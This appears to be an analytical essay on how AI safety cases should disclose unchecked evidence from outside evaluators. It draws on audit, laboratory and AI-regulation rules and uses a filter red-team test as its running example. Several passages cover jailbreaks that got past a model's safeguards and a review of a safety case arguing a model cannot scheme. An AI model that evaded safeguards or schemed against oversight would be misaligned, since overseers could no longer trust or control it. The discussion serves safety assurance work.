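| Fact about the filter test | GSN | CAE with Assurance 2.0 | SACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm reported 998 stopped attempts | Goal with the report as its solution | Claim about what the report states, directly above the report | Asserted claim |
| The developer trusts the firm's scoring and will not check it | Assumption | Residual doubt, with the reasons for accepting it | Assumed |
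| The developer still has to find out how skilled the testers were | Undeveloped goal | Open defeater | Needs support |
| The firm has its own argument that its testers were skilled | Away goal, with a contract | Separate subcase | As cited |

None of these systems has a standard mark that means "from an outside party and unchecked". A search for assumed claims in a SACM file would return the firm's scoring along with other assumptions, such as how many people will use the model. The author can distinguish unchecked claims from outside parties by starting each one with the same phrase, such as "Taken on trust from", followed by the party's name.

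### What the international standard requires

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the international standard for assurance cases, which include safety cases as well as arguments about other properties such as security and reliability. Under its current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), an assurance case has three parts: a top-level claim with its support, a set of evidence items and a report that introduces the case. Authors may use any notation, but must show how their case maps onto this structure and record how they met the requirements.

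Each evidence item has four fields. For the filter test, they might read as follows:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The artefact itself | The firm's 12-page report |
| Scope | Filter version 4, through the public interface, English only |
| Uncertainty, including the credibility of the source and the accuracy of the measurement | The firm has tested similar filters. The developer has not seen the transcripts, and nobody has repeated the test |
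| Assumptions | The firm scored the attempts correctly |

The uncertainty field is the closest the standard has to a place for marking outside evidence as unverified. ISO/IEC/IEEE list authenticity, trustworthiness and competence as examples of what credibility covers. They do not list independence or verification, but an author may add both.

The 2011 edition of the standard set no requirements on the quality of a case's contents, and the 2022 edition keeps that position. An author could write "the source is credible" in the uncertainty field and give no reason. This fits oddly with the definition of an assurance case in the same document, which calls for a "convincing and sound argument". A sound argument has only true premises, but the standard defines the structure of a case and leaves readers to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. If a developer advertises conformity with 15026-2,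 readers therefore learn how the case is organised but very little about whether to believe it.

One rule in the standard may encourage authors to hide gaps. A case is incomplete if its main claim rests on an undeveloped argument, meaning a placeholder for an argument the author has yet to supply, but no such rule applies to assumptions. A developer under pressure to finish could therefore change "we still need to check the firm's scoring" to "we assume the firm's scoring is correct" and complete the case without learning anything new. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing successive versions and asking for a reason whenever an open item has become an assumption.

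### Do the AI templates have a place for it?

General notations leave the author to decide much of what to record, so a template made for AI could help by prompting for the missing information. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and builds reusable templates from them. It sorts evidence into seven families, including test results, expert judgement and data from real use. The families are based on the kind of evidence, not on who produced it, so the firm's report on the filter would go in the same family as the developer's own tests.

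The templates touch on the problem. One sentence lists independence and reproducibility among the qualities evidence must have, and one pattern includes independent audits of the experimental design. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teaming results are hard to verify or reproduce because methods vary so much. But they treat verification results as inputs to the safety case and do not model the verification process itself. They propose a separate tool that government bodies or accredited third parties could use to check that evidence is authentic, which would leave the checking to a later stage.

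In their case study of a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of the two people who score each bid for a public contract. The evidence came from a trial on 200 synthetic bids, in which human-AI pairs disagreed 2.8% of the time and human pairs 3.0%. The example statement of this evidence covers the dataset, the statistical methods and the documents the trial produced. It leaves out who ran the trial, who analysed the results and whether anyone else checked them, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether a contractor had done all the work.

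The BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues set out in GSN, has suitable tools for marking unverified evidence. Its modules start out as undeveloped, and it uses assurance claim points. Habli and colleagues illustrate evidence about general-purpose models with a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the UK and US government institutes, which found that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) could make the model assist with potentially harmful requests. This evidence comes from outside parties, but the example does not discuss whether anybody had checked the institutes' work. Another module, on transparency, covers claims about how a system was developed and who supplied its parts. An author could record the provenance of evidence there, although the example given is about the choice of training data.

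*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* checked Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro against the rules of CAE and found that DeepMind had attached evidence directly to claims, with no argument explaining why the evidence supported them. DeepMind had also identified several defeaters but still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but DeepMind had neither estimated those risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

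The reviewers then listed at length what developers should give future reviewers, including the full design of each test, the prompts and tools, the version of the model, the reasons for each threshold and the weakest parts of the argument. The list doesn't include who produced each item of evidence or who checked it. This may be because DeepMind's case relied mainly on its own tests, so the reviewers had little reason to raise the question. Reviewers of a case that relied on outside evaluators would face it immediately.

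So none of the three has a dedicated place for unverified outside evidence, and the general standard from 2022 comes closer than any of them. A template could easily fill this gap by adding two required entries to every item of evidence, one for who produced it and one for any checks done on it. Both could come from the provenance record.

### Weak sources in tidy boxes

Critics of diagrams object that boxes make every source look equally respectable. In one of two good examples from DeepMind's safety case, a box labelled "expert consensus" sat under the claim that a misaligned AI would need at least basic situational awareness (some knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. The reviewers found that the box rested on two outside publications. One supported the view that deliberate scheming needs some awareness, but did not establish how much. The other also described ways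 for AI systems to go wrong without such awareness. Neither showed that experts agreed on the threshold DeepMind had chosen.

The second box, "threat modelling and examples", supported the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for the threat models and examples but found only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy between AI systems and employees. As a counterexample, they cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million computers although nobody involved was trying to evade oversight.

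Bloomfield and Rushby would reply that the remedy is a more rigorous diagram. They want the claims in each step to guarantee the one above, so that doubts have "nowhere to hide". The "expert consensus" box would then have needed a claim that the cited experts agree on the threshold, and anyone looking for evidence for that claim would have noticed the problem. The DeepMind review gives this reply some support, because the labels were specific enough for the reviewers to compare them with the text. That would have been harder if the same points had been scattered through pages of prose.

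But this kind of rigour applies to the steps between claims, and it cannot show that a claim at the bottom is true. An author can add "the firm's report is trustworthy" to the filter argument and put a box labelled "supplier assessment" underneath. The argument is then valid, but it has the same weakness one level down, because someone still has to examine the assessment itself. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that the people who judge evidence and assumptions are fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that such reviewers usually get involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end.

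Bloomfield and colleagues also insist that a case is much more than its diagram, and expect a written explanation to accompany it. They are right, but people copy the diagram alone into presentations for executives who have little time to decide whether to approve a release. The author should therefore put the limitation in the diagram's box. "Outside firm's test report" would become "Outside firm's test report; transcripts not seen, test not repeated". The longer label is uglier, but it may lead someone in the meeting to ask why nobody has seen the transcripts.

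## Wording the limitation: rules from testing laboratories and financial audit

A diagram can carry a label such as "transcripts not seen, test not repeated", but the text of a safety case also has to explain how the missing checks affect the conclusion. Laboratories and auditors have long had to write such explanations. A laboratory may send part of a job to another laboratory, and a firm auditing a multinational may have a local firm audit a foreign subsidiary. The reader then needs to know whose work the report contains and who is responsible for it.

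Under the rules for testing laboratories and financial audits, a report's author has three choices: check the other party's work and take responsibility for it, state who did which part, or leave the other party's part out of the conclusion.

### Testing laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The current edition is ISO (2017), which its publisher confirmed in August 2023. IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018) reproduces the standard's requirements clause by clause. Several of them concern work or information supplied by others, and these are easy to apply to AI.

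| Clause | What the laboratory must do | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8.2.1 p | Clearly identify results from external providers | A developer marks the results in its safety case that came from a contractor |
| 7.8.2.2, on data | Identify data the customer supplied, and add a disclaimer if the customer's information can affect the validity of the results | An evaluator marks the findings that depend on the developer's answers to an assurance checklist |
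| 7.8.2.2, on samples | State that the results apply to the sample as received, if someone else took the sample | An evaluator states that its results apply to the checkpoint the developer sent |
| 7.4.3 | If the customer wants a test despite a known problem with the item, state which results the problem may affect | An evaluator that received the model without its usual tools lists the tests this may have affected |

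The laboratory is responsible for everything in its report except the information the customer provided. It therefore remains responsible for an external provider's wrong result, even if the report names the provider. The laboratory must also have criteria for choosing and monitoring its providers, tell the customer in advance which activities the providers will perform, and get the customer's approval.

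The rule on customer data is fairly new. NIST's *ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018) compares the reporting clauses of the 2005 and 2017 editions and lists no 2005 equivalent for it. It may be the most useful clause for AI, because the developer is usually the evaluator's customer and supplies both the model and much of the information about it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, Anthropic's first answer about training pressure on the model's written reasoning turned out to be wrong. A disclaimer modeled on clause 7.8.2.2 would have shown readers which of METR's findings depended on that answer.

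An AI developer is the customer when an evaluator reports on its model. When the developer cites that evaluator in a safety case, it is in the laboratory's position and has to identify which results came from outside. If it leaves out the evaluator's disclaimer, readers of the safety case will see the finding but not the warning that came with it.

Laboratories also may not claim to conform to the standard for activities they outsource on an ongoing basis. By the same logic, a developer that always hires other firms to test for biological risks should not present those tests as evidence of its own expertise.

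### One auditor answers for everyone

When a company has subsidiaries in several countries, a single firm usually signs the audit report on the whole group, although other auditors may have examined parts of it. The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, calls the signing firm the group auditor and the others component auditors in *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), or ISA 600. Under ISA 600, the group auditor's report must not mention a component auditor unless the law requires it. If the law requires a mention, the report must also say that the mention does not diminish the group auditor's responsibility for the opinion.

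Before signing, the group auditor must confirm that the component auditors are competent and will comply with the rules on independence. It must also direct and supervise them and review their work. The component auditors report their overall conclusions, errors above a set size and signs of bias among managers. The group auditor then decides whether it needs to read more of their working papers. If their work is inadequate, the group auditor must arrange more, and if it has serious concerns about their competence or independence, it must obtain the evidence without them.

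When a foreign law prevents a component auditor from sending its papers abroad, the IAASB suggests visiting the auditor to read them, reading them remotely, or asking for a memorandum and discussing it. AI developers and evaluators could use the same methods when transcripts are too sensitive to hand over.

This arrangement gives readers one firm to hold to account, and because that firm can't blame anyone else, it has a strong reason to check the other firms' work. But readers can't tell from the report how much of the work other firms did, and they must trust that the group auditor supervised it properly. They may not be able to assume this soon after a change in the rules. ICAEW's *Group auditing*, which covers the British version of the standard, quotes a trainer's impression that guidance on the changes is slow to reach front-line staff at mid-sized firms.

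### Naming the division

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, allows another option. Its *AS 1206* lets a lead auditor divide responsibility with another firm. The lead auditor's report must then name the other firm, refer to that firm's report and disclose how much that firm audited, for example as a percentage of total assets and revenue. In the model wording, the lead auditor states that it did not audit the subsidiary and that its opinion on the subsidiary's amounts is "based solely on the report of Firm ABC".

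AS 1206 replaced AS 1205 for audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024, according to CAQ (2024), a body that represents American audit firms. When the PCAOB adopted AS 1206, CPA Practice Advisor (2022) reported that auditors do not often divide responsibility. When they do, the lead auditor does not supervise the other firm's work.

The rules limit when a lead auditor can divide responsibility with another firm and how much of the audit it can leave to that firm. The other firm must confirm in writing that it is independent and licensed, and that it followed the PCAOB's standards. It must also be registered with the PCAOB if it played a substantial part. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, the lead auditor must do enough of the audit itself to justify its role, judged by the importance and risks of the parts it examined. If the conditions for dividing responsibility are not met,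 the lead auditor must do the missing work, limit or withhold its opinion, or withdraw.

Two further duties in AS 1206 would improve AI safety cases. The lead auditor must make sure that someone has tested how the other firm's figures were combined with the rest of the accounts. In a safety case, the developer should check that an outside test supports the claim it is cited for, even if the developer can't check the test itself. The lead auditor must also repeat any reservation in the other firm's opinion, unless the matter is clearly trivial. Under the same rule, a developer that quotes an evaluator's conclusion would have to quote the evaluator's stated limits too.

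### Qualified opinion or disclaimer

When auditors can't get enough evidence about part of the accounts by any means, IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, determines what they write. This depends on whether the possible error is material, meaning large enough to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts, and whether it is pervasive. An error is pervasive if it is not confined to particular items, if it is confined but could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure fundamental to understanding them.

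| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion for lack of evidence, the auditor approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the matter and explains why the evidence was missing, while in a disclaimer the auditor gives no opinion. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the latest Irish version, keeps the same table for financial periods starting on or after 15 December 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board exposure drafts* describes a proposal by American standard-setters to also allow both options in attestation reviews, a lighter kind of examination.

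The IAASB illustrates the qualified opinion with a group with total assets of $60 million, including a $15 million stake in a foreign company. The group auditor was denied access to that company's records, managers and auditors. It had read the company's audited accounts and the other auditor's report on them, but still concluded that it lacked sufficient evidence about the stake. Many AI developers are in much the same position when they have read an outside firm's report but have no access to the data. By the IAASB's standard, reading the report would not count as checking the work.

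The unchecked stake in this example is a quarter of the group's assets, yet the auditor judges that the possible effect is not pervasive. ISA 705 sets no fixed percentage at which a qualified opinion must become a disclaimer, so the auditor decides by professional judgement.

A developer writing a safety case can apply the same distinction. Suppose nobody has checked an outside party's test of a filter, and only the argument about cyberattacks depends on that filter. The developer can then conclude that its model is safe enough "except for" that threat. If the arguments about cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud all depend on the filter, a single exception would be misleading, and the developer should say that it can't reach a conclusion about misuse.

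ISA 705 also covers cases where the auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but can't form an opinion because of how they might interact. The IAASB expects this to be extremely rare. It is probably more common in AI, because separate evaluations of the same model are likely to share faults.

If a company's managers restrict an audit after it has begun, and the restriction is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor must ask them to lift it. If they refuse, the auditor takes the matter to the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor instead withdraws or, where that isn't possible, issues a disclaimer. An AI evaluator could follow most of these steps, but publishing a disclaimer would be more suitable than withdrawing quietly, because it would at least show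 the public that someone tried to check and could not.

Under ISA 705, an auditor who couldn't carry out one procedure has no limitation to report if another procedure provided enough evidence. By the same reasoning, a developer that never saw an outside firm's test transcripts but repeated the whole test itself could describe what it did and leave out the disclaimer.

### Leaving a subcontractor out

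Companies that store or process data for others often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines their controls over matters such as security and privacy. The company can choose between two ways of presenting its subcontractors, such as the owner of its data centre. The PCAOB's auditing interpretation *AI 18* defines both for controls over financial reporting, and a SOC 2 examination offers the same choice, according to an appendix to Blanco and Best's written statement (2022) on cybersecurity in health benefit plans.

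Under the carve-out method, the company leaves the subcontractor's controls out of its description, and the auditor does not examine them. The auditor's report must state this and summarise what the subcontractor does. Under the inclusive method, the description covers the subcontractor's controls and distinguishes them from the company's own, and the auditor tests both. The inclusive method takes more organising because the subcontractor is generally not the auditor's client and may be unwilling to take part. Schellman, an audit firm, cites the difficulty of getting a subcontractor's full cooperation as a reason a company might choose the carve-out method.

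According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a company that carves out a subcontractor must still describe the subcontractor's services and the types of controls it expects the subcontractor to have. Under the PCAOB's interpretation, the company must disclose that the subcontractor exists but ordinarily doesn't have to name it. If a company conceals a subcontractor that does significant work, the auditor may have to issue a qualified or adverse opinion on the company's description.

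The weakness of the method is that a company can exclude the part its customers worry about most and still have an accurate report. Some examinations don't allow this. The appendix to Blanco and Best's statement contrasts SOC 2 with the cybersecurity risk management examination, where managers answer for all controls in the programme, including those that third parties operate. The stricter rule suits AI safety cases better when the excluded part is a safeguard. If an outside vendor decides who may use a model without its usual filters, a case that carves out the vendor provides very little evidence about whether dangerous users can get that access.

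American attestation standards are also being rewritten. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* reports that two drafts were open for comment until 30 June 2026. Safety case authors who borrow wording from SOC reports should check it against the final versions.

### Three statements for one test

The filter example from the discussion of diagrams can show how each choice would read in a safety case. The outside firm, here given the invented name Larkfield, made 1,000 attempts to get past the filter, and two succeeded. The developer made 100 attempts of its own, and none succeeded. The developer claims that the filter stops at least 99% of skilled attempts. In this example, 99% is also its minimum for releasing the model to the public, and below that it will serve only customers it has vetted.

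Every limitation statement needs four things:

- what the author did not check
- why not
- how much of the conclusion depends on it
- what would change if it were wrong

The first three come from laboratory and audit rules. The fourth goes further than the audit rules. In the IAASB's example, the auditor writes only that it could not determine whether the figures needed adjusting. Safety case writers can usually say more, because they know which claims depend on the result and what they would do without those claims.

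Simple statistics can show how much the claim in this example depends on Larkfield. If Larkfield's attempts were independent and typical of skilled attackers, two successes in 1,000 would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of such attempts succeed, which supports the claim of 99%. On the same assumptions, the developer's own test, with no successes in 100 attempts, shows only that the rate is below about 3%, which supports a claim of 97%.

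If the developer checks the work and takes responsibility for it, the statement might read:

> In March 2026, Larkfield made 1,000 attempts to get past version 4 of the filter, and two succeeded. We read and rescored all 1,000 transcripts and repeated 200 of the attempts. We take full responsibility for this result. We did not check whether Larkfield's testers were as skilled as the attackers we expect, because we know of no accepted measure of that skill. Our claim that the filter stops at least 99% of skilled attempts depends on the testers being that skilled. If real attackers are much better, the claim is wrong and we will restrict the model to vetted customers.

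A developer that has checked a great deal will usually still have something to disclose. Under ISA 600, the developer would leave out Larkfield's name, but AI developers should follow the testing laboratories' rule and include it. Larkfield might have a financial interest in the result, and readers can't check for one unless they know who ran the test.

If the developer instead names the division, it could write:

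> Larkfield carried out the main test of the filter. It made 1,000 of the 1,100 attempts behind our claim that the filter stops at least 99% of skilled attempts. Our statement that only two of Larkfield's attempts succeeded is based solely on its report, which we publish with this safety case. We have not seen the transcripts, because our contract did not entitle us to them, and we have not repeated the test. Larkfield has tested four similar filters, and we paid it for this test. Our own 100 attempts support only a claim that the filter stops at least 97%. If Larkfield's result is wrong, we cannot justify public release and will restrict the model to vetted customers.

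This version is the most demanding for the reader, who has to decide whether to trust Larkfield. It is fair only if the reader can see Larkfield's report and knows something about the firm. It also discloses that the decision to release the model depends on work the developer has not checked, and some developers will probably then decide they should have asked for the transcripts.

If the developer excludes the test, it could write:

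> Larkfield tested the filter in March 2026. We have not seen its transcripts, because our contract did not entitle us to them, so we give the filter no credit for this test. We rely on our own 100 attempts and claim only that the filter stops at least 97% of skilled attempts. That is too low for public release, so this safety case covers vetted customers only. No part of our conclusion depends on Larkfield's count. We have added to our list of known weaknesses the two successful attempts that Larkfield reported.

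The last sentence matters because a developer could otherwise use exclusion to discard unfavorable results. If Larkfield had reported 200 successes, the developer could not honestly set the report aside merely because it had not seen the transcripts. Excluding a test must also change the developer's claim. If the developer said it was ignoring Larkfield's test but kept claiming 99%, it would still be relying on the test.

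Checking the outside firm's work is best when a release depends on it and the developer can get the data. If the developer can't get the data, excluding the result is safer than stating the division of responsibility, but it may be too cautious if the firm is clearly better at the test than the developer. A developer with no biologists, for example, has little evidence of its own to use instead.

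### When disclaimers become boilerplate

Clause 7.8.2.1 l of ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratory reports to state that the results relate only to the items tested. European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting* deals with a laboratory that left the statement out because its report already gave the product's serial number. The accreditors ruled that every test report needs the statement, even if the customer agrees in writing to waive it, because it is meant for any user of the report.

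They were right that the customer is not the only reader. In AI, the customer is often the developer, which may be willing to drop a disclaimer that the public needs. But a disclaimer that appears in every report can't help anyone tell a doubtful result from a solid one, and regular readers soon stop noticing it.

*Performing an attest engagement*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a related warning from accountants that the push for high-volume, "fast and easy" SOC services may reduce quality and objectivity. This is professional opinion rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason not to assume that AI developers could solve the problem by adopting an established format, since a standard form is easy to fill in without thinking.

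Limitations in audit opinions are less likely to become boilerplate because they have consequences. The auditor must put "Qualified Opinion" in the heading, give reasons specific to the company and change the wording of the opinion. Companies dislike this, so the threat of a qualified opinion gives them a reason to provide the missing evidence, which an appendix on "limitations of external testing" does not.

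AI developers could copy these features without copying the format. The limitation should appear beside the claim it affects, and again in the summary if the decision to release depends on it. A statement is likely to be boilerplate if it could go into another company's safety case unchanged, as "External evaluations have inherent limitations" could. A more useful statement would be specific to the case, such as "We have not seen the transcripts of Larkfield's 1,000 attempts." Gaps that don't affect any conclusion belong only in the provenance record, because a list of forty limitations can hide the one that matters.

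These rules don't stop a developer from writing a precise disclaimer and then ignoring it. But a precise disclaimer is easier to hold against the developer later than boilerplate, which is meant to protect the developer.

### Where the comparison with auditing fails

Auditors can measure the unchecked part in money, but safety cases have no settled measure of materiality. Larkfield made 1,000 of the 1,100 attempts (91%), but that share doesn't show how much of the argument depends on Larkfield's work, since 100 attempts by experts may reveal more than 1,000 by beginners. The removal test described earlier is a better substitute than the share of attempts, and the three statements apply it to the release decision.

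That substitute works for one result at a time. Auditors also worry that many small errors, each acceptable alone, may add up to a large one. Under ISA 600, the group auditor therefore sets a lower threshold for each component than for the group as a whole. A safety case might rest on ten unchecked outside results, each with a 2% chance of being wrong in a way that defeats the conclusion. If the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one result is wrong in this way. The author could truthfully call each gap minor, and there is no agreed limit on the total doubt in a case.

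AI evaluators also have no licensing system like the one behind the American rule. When a lead auditor relies solely on Firm ABC, readers know that the firm has declared itself independent, licensed and in compliance with the PCAOB's standards. A developer that relies solely on Larkfield can't offer that assurance, and copying the auditor's sentence would wrongly imply it. The developer therefore has to add what a licence would otherwise have covered, such as Larkfield's experience, who paid it and which method it followed.

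A more basic difference is who judges how serious a gap in the evidence is. A company writes its own accounts, but an outside auditor decides whether a gap calls for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. The developer of a safety case both writes the argument and judges its gaps, so it has a reason to prefer milder wording even if it is honest about the facts. An external reviewer assessing the case should judge the gaps separately, and the developer should publish both judgements if they differ.

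## What AI laws, company policies and reporting standards require

The rules for AI developers are newer and looser than the detailed rules auditors and laboratories have for reporting other people's work. A European code, two American state laws, a White House accord and the companies' own policies all deal with outside evaluators, but mostly with whether a developer uses them and how it treats them. The example of Larkfield, the invented firm whose transcripts the developer never saw, can show how much each of these would require the developer to tell its readers.

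### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them, but companies may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties themselves are binding, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

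The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A signatory can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. It can also go ahead without an evaluator if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

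An evaluator is independent under the code if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The code has no threshold for how much paid work counts as dependence. Larkfield would probably count as independent if the filter test was a small part of its business, but not if the developer supplied most of its income.

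Before a model goes on the market, the developer must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. On outside evaluators, the report must include:

- any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows
- the reasons for choosing them, based on the code's qualification criteria
- the access and other resources they received, unless they tell the AI Office directly
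- whether and how their input informed the decision to go ahead

This would give the AI Office much of Larkfield's provenance record, but not the fee. The developer hands over the evaluators' reports "without implicit endorsement", so neither the developer nor the evaluators appear to speak for the other. But this also lets the developer submit Larkfield's report without taking responsibility for it or disclosing that the developer never checked it.

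The code comes closest to requiring verification in its rule that evaluations must be reproducible, meaning that someone with the same data, code and conditions could get consistent results. A developer may show this through "reproductions by independent third parties", by giving the AI Office enough of the data and code, or by using publicly available tools. Under the last two options, an evaluation can count as reproducible even if nobody has reproduced it.

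The Model Report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The wording suggests that this includes outside tests. If so, the developer would have to get some transcripts from Larkfield. Five transcripts are enough to reveal a very common fault, but they would usually miss one that affected one attempt in 20. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

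The code forbids a developer to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without "express permission from the evaluators". Evaluators need this protection because a test loses much of its value once the developer has studied it. But a developer that never asked for permission could later cite the code as its reason for not checking the evaluator's work. The contract with the evaluator should settle before the test begins whether the developer may store and analyse this data.

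The code requires evaluation teams to have adequate staff, and it explicitly lets a developer rely on an outside evaluator's assurance that the evaluator's own team meets this requirement.

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The public sees much less, because developers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level.

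An author who wants to disclose that nobody checked Larkfield's work can do so in the Model Report, which must state the foreseeable conditions under which the safety justification would no longer hold. One such condition is that Larkfield's count proves to be wrong. The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its assessments. Developers may use either provision for unverified outside work, though the code does not tell them to.

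### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

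Larkfield's client could probably satisfy the second provision with one sentence in its system card, such as "An outside firm tested our safeguards against cyberattacks." It would not have to name Larkfield, say who paid for the test or mention the transcripts.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that called Larkfield's result "independently verified" would be taking a legal risk. One that only repeated Larkfield's figure would have a better defence, because the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. It is unclear whether repeating a figure without seeing the data would count as reasonable.

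A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise there to check every outside result that a release depends on would be legally binding. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that fines can reach $1 million per violation but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

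Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). The act will add little on this subject, because its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that it uses the same phrase as California's law about the extent of evaluators' involvement. The act does create an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee the law.

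California and New York also considered requiring audits. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. New York's bill, as introduced, would have required large developers to hire auditors to verify compliance. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither requirement made it into the final laws.

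Those audits might not have covered Larkfield's transcripts anyway. In California, the auditors would have assessed whether a developer followed its own safety protocols. If the protocol called for an outside test of the filter, an auditor could have confirmed that Larkfield ran one without checking whether Larkfield counted correctly.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that its steps are voluntary, though the accord says it may make sense to turn them into law later. Each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*,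 2026). The auditor is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

None of the commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's name, terms or findings. The accord has no penalties and does not say who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal weight, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

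On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

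The accord covers controls, but a safety case also depends on evidence. An auditor could confirm that the filter was switched on and that engineers responded to its alarms without forming a view on whether it stops 99% of skilled attempts.

The federal task force that oversees the AI Responsibility Accord is considering how the government could verify safety claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". The task force was created on 4 October and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

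### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, treats outside tests within a risk report separately from outside reviews of the whole report.

Under Anthropic's policy, a risk report will document evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate" and their results, but it doesn't have to name the outside party, describe the terms it worked under or identify who checked the work. Anthropic may also redact material to honour contracts with third parties. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, but a confidentiality clause could keep an evaluator's name out of the public version.

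Under its policy, Anthropic is working towards regular public reviews of its risk reports. It commits to one only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review, which may be private.

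Reviewers must have significant experience of dangerous-capability evaluations and should understand how they can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out any team whose income and standing depend entirely on continued work with AI companies such as Anthropic. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors may not have a relative, partner or housemate there. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewers and needs the trust's approval.

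These rules are strict for such a small field. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Anthropic's rule would exclude any of them whose partner or relative works at Anthropic. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety arguments, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers.

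The reviewers receive the risk report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment within 30 days. They see all of it except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The policy also promises them "some time" spent answering their questions, but not the data behind each test. If a risk report cited Larkfield, a reviewer might see only the figure of two successes in 1,000.

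The published review must cover whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. It must also assess the redactions, including whether any matter to the reviewer's disagreements. A reviewer could raise unverified outside evidence when assessing the report's information or reasoning, but the policy doesn't require this.

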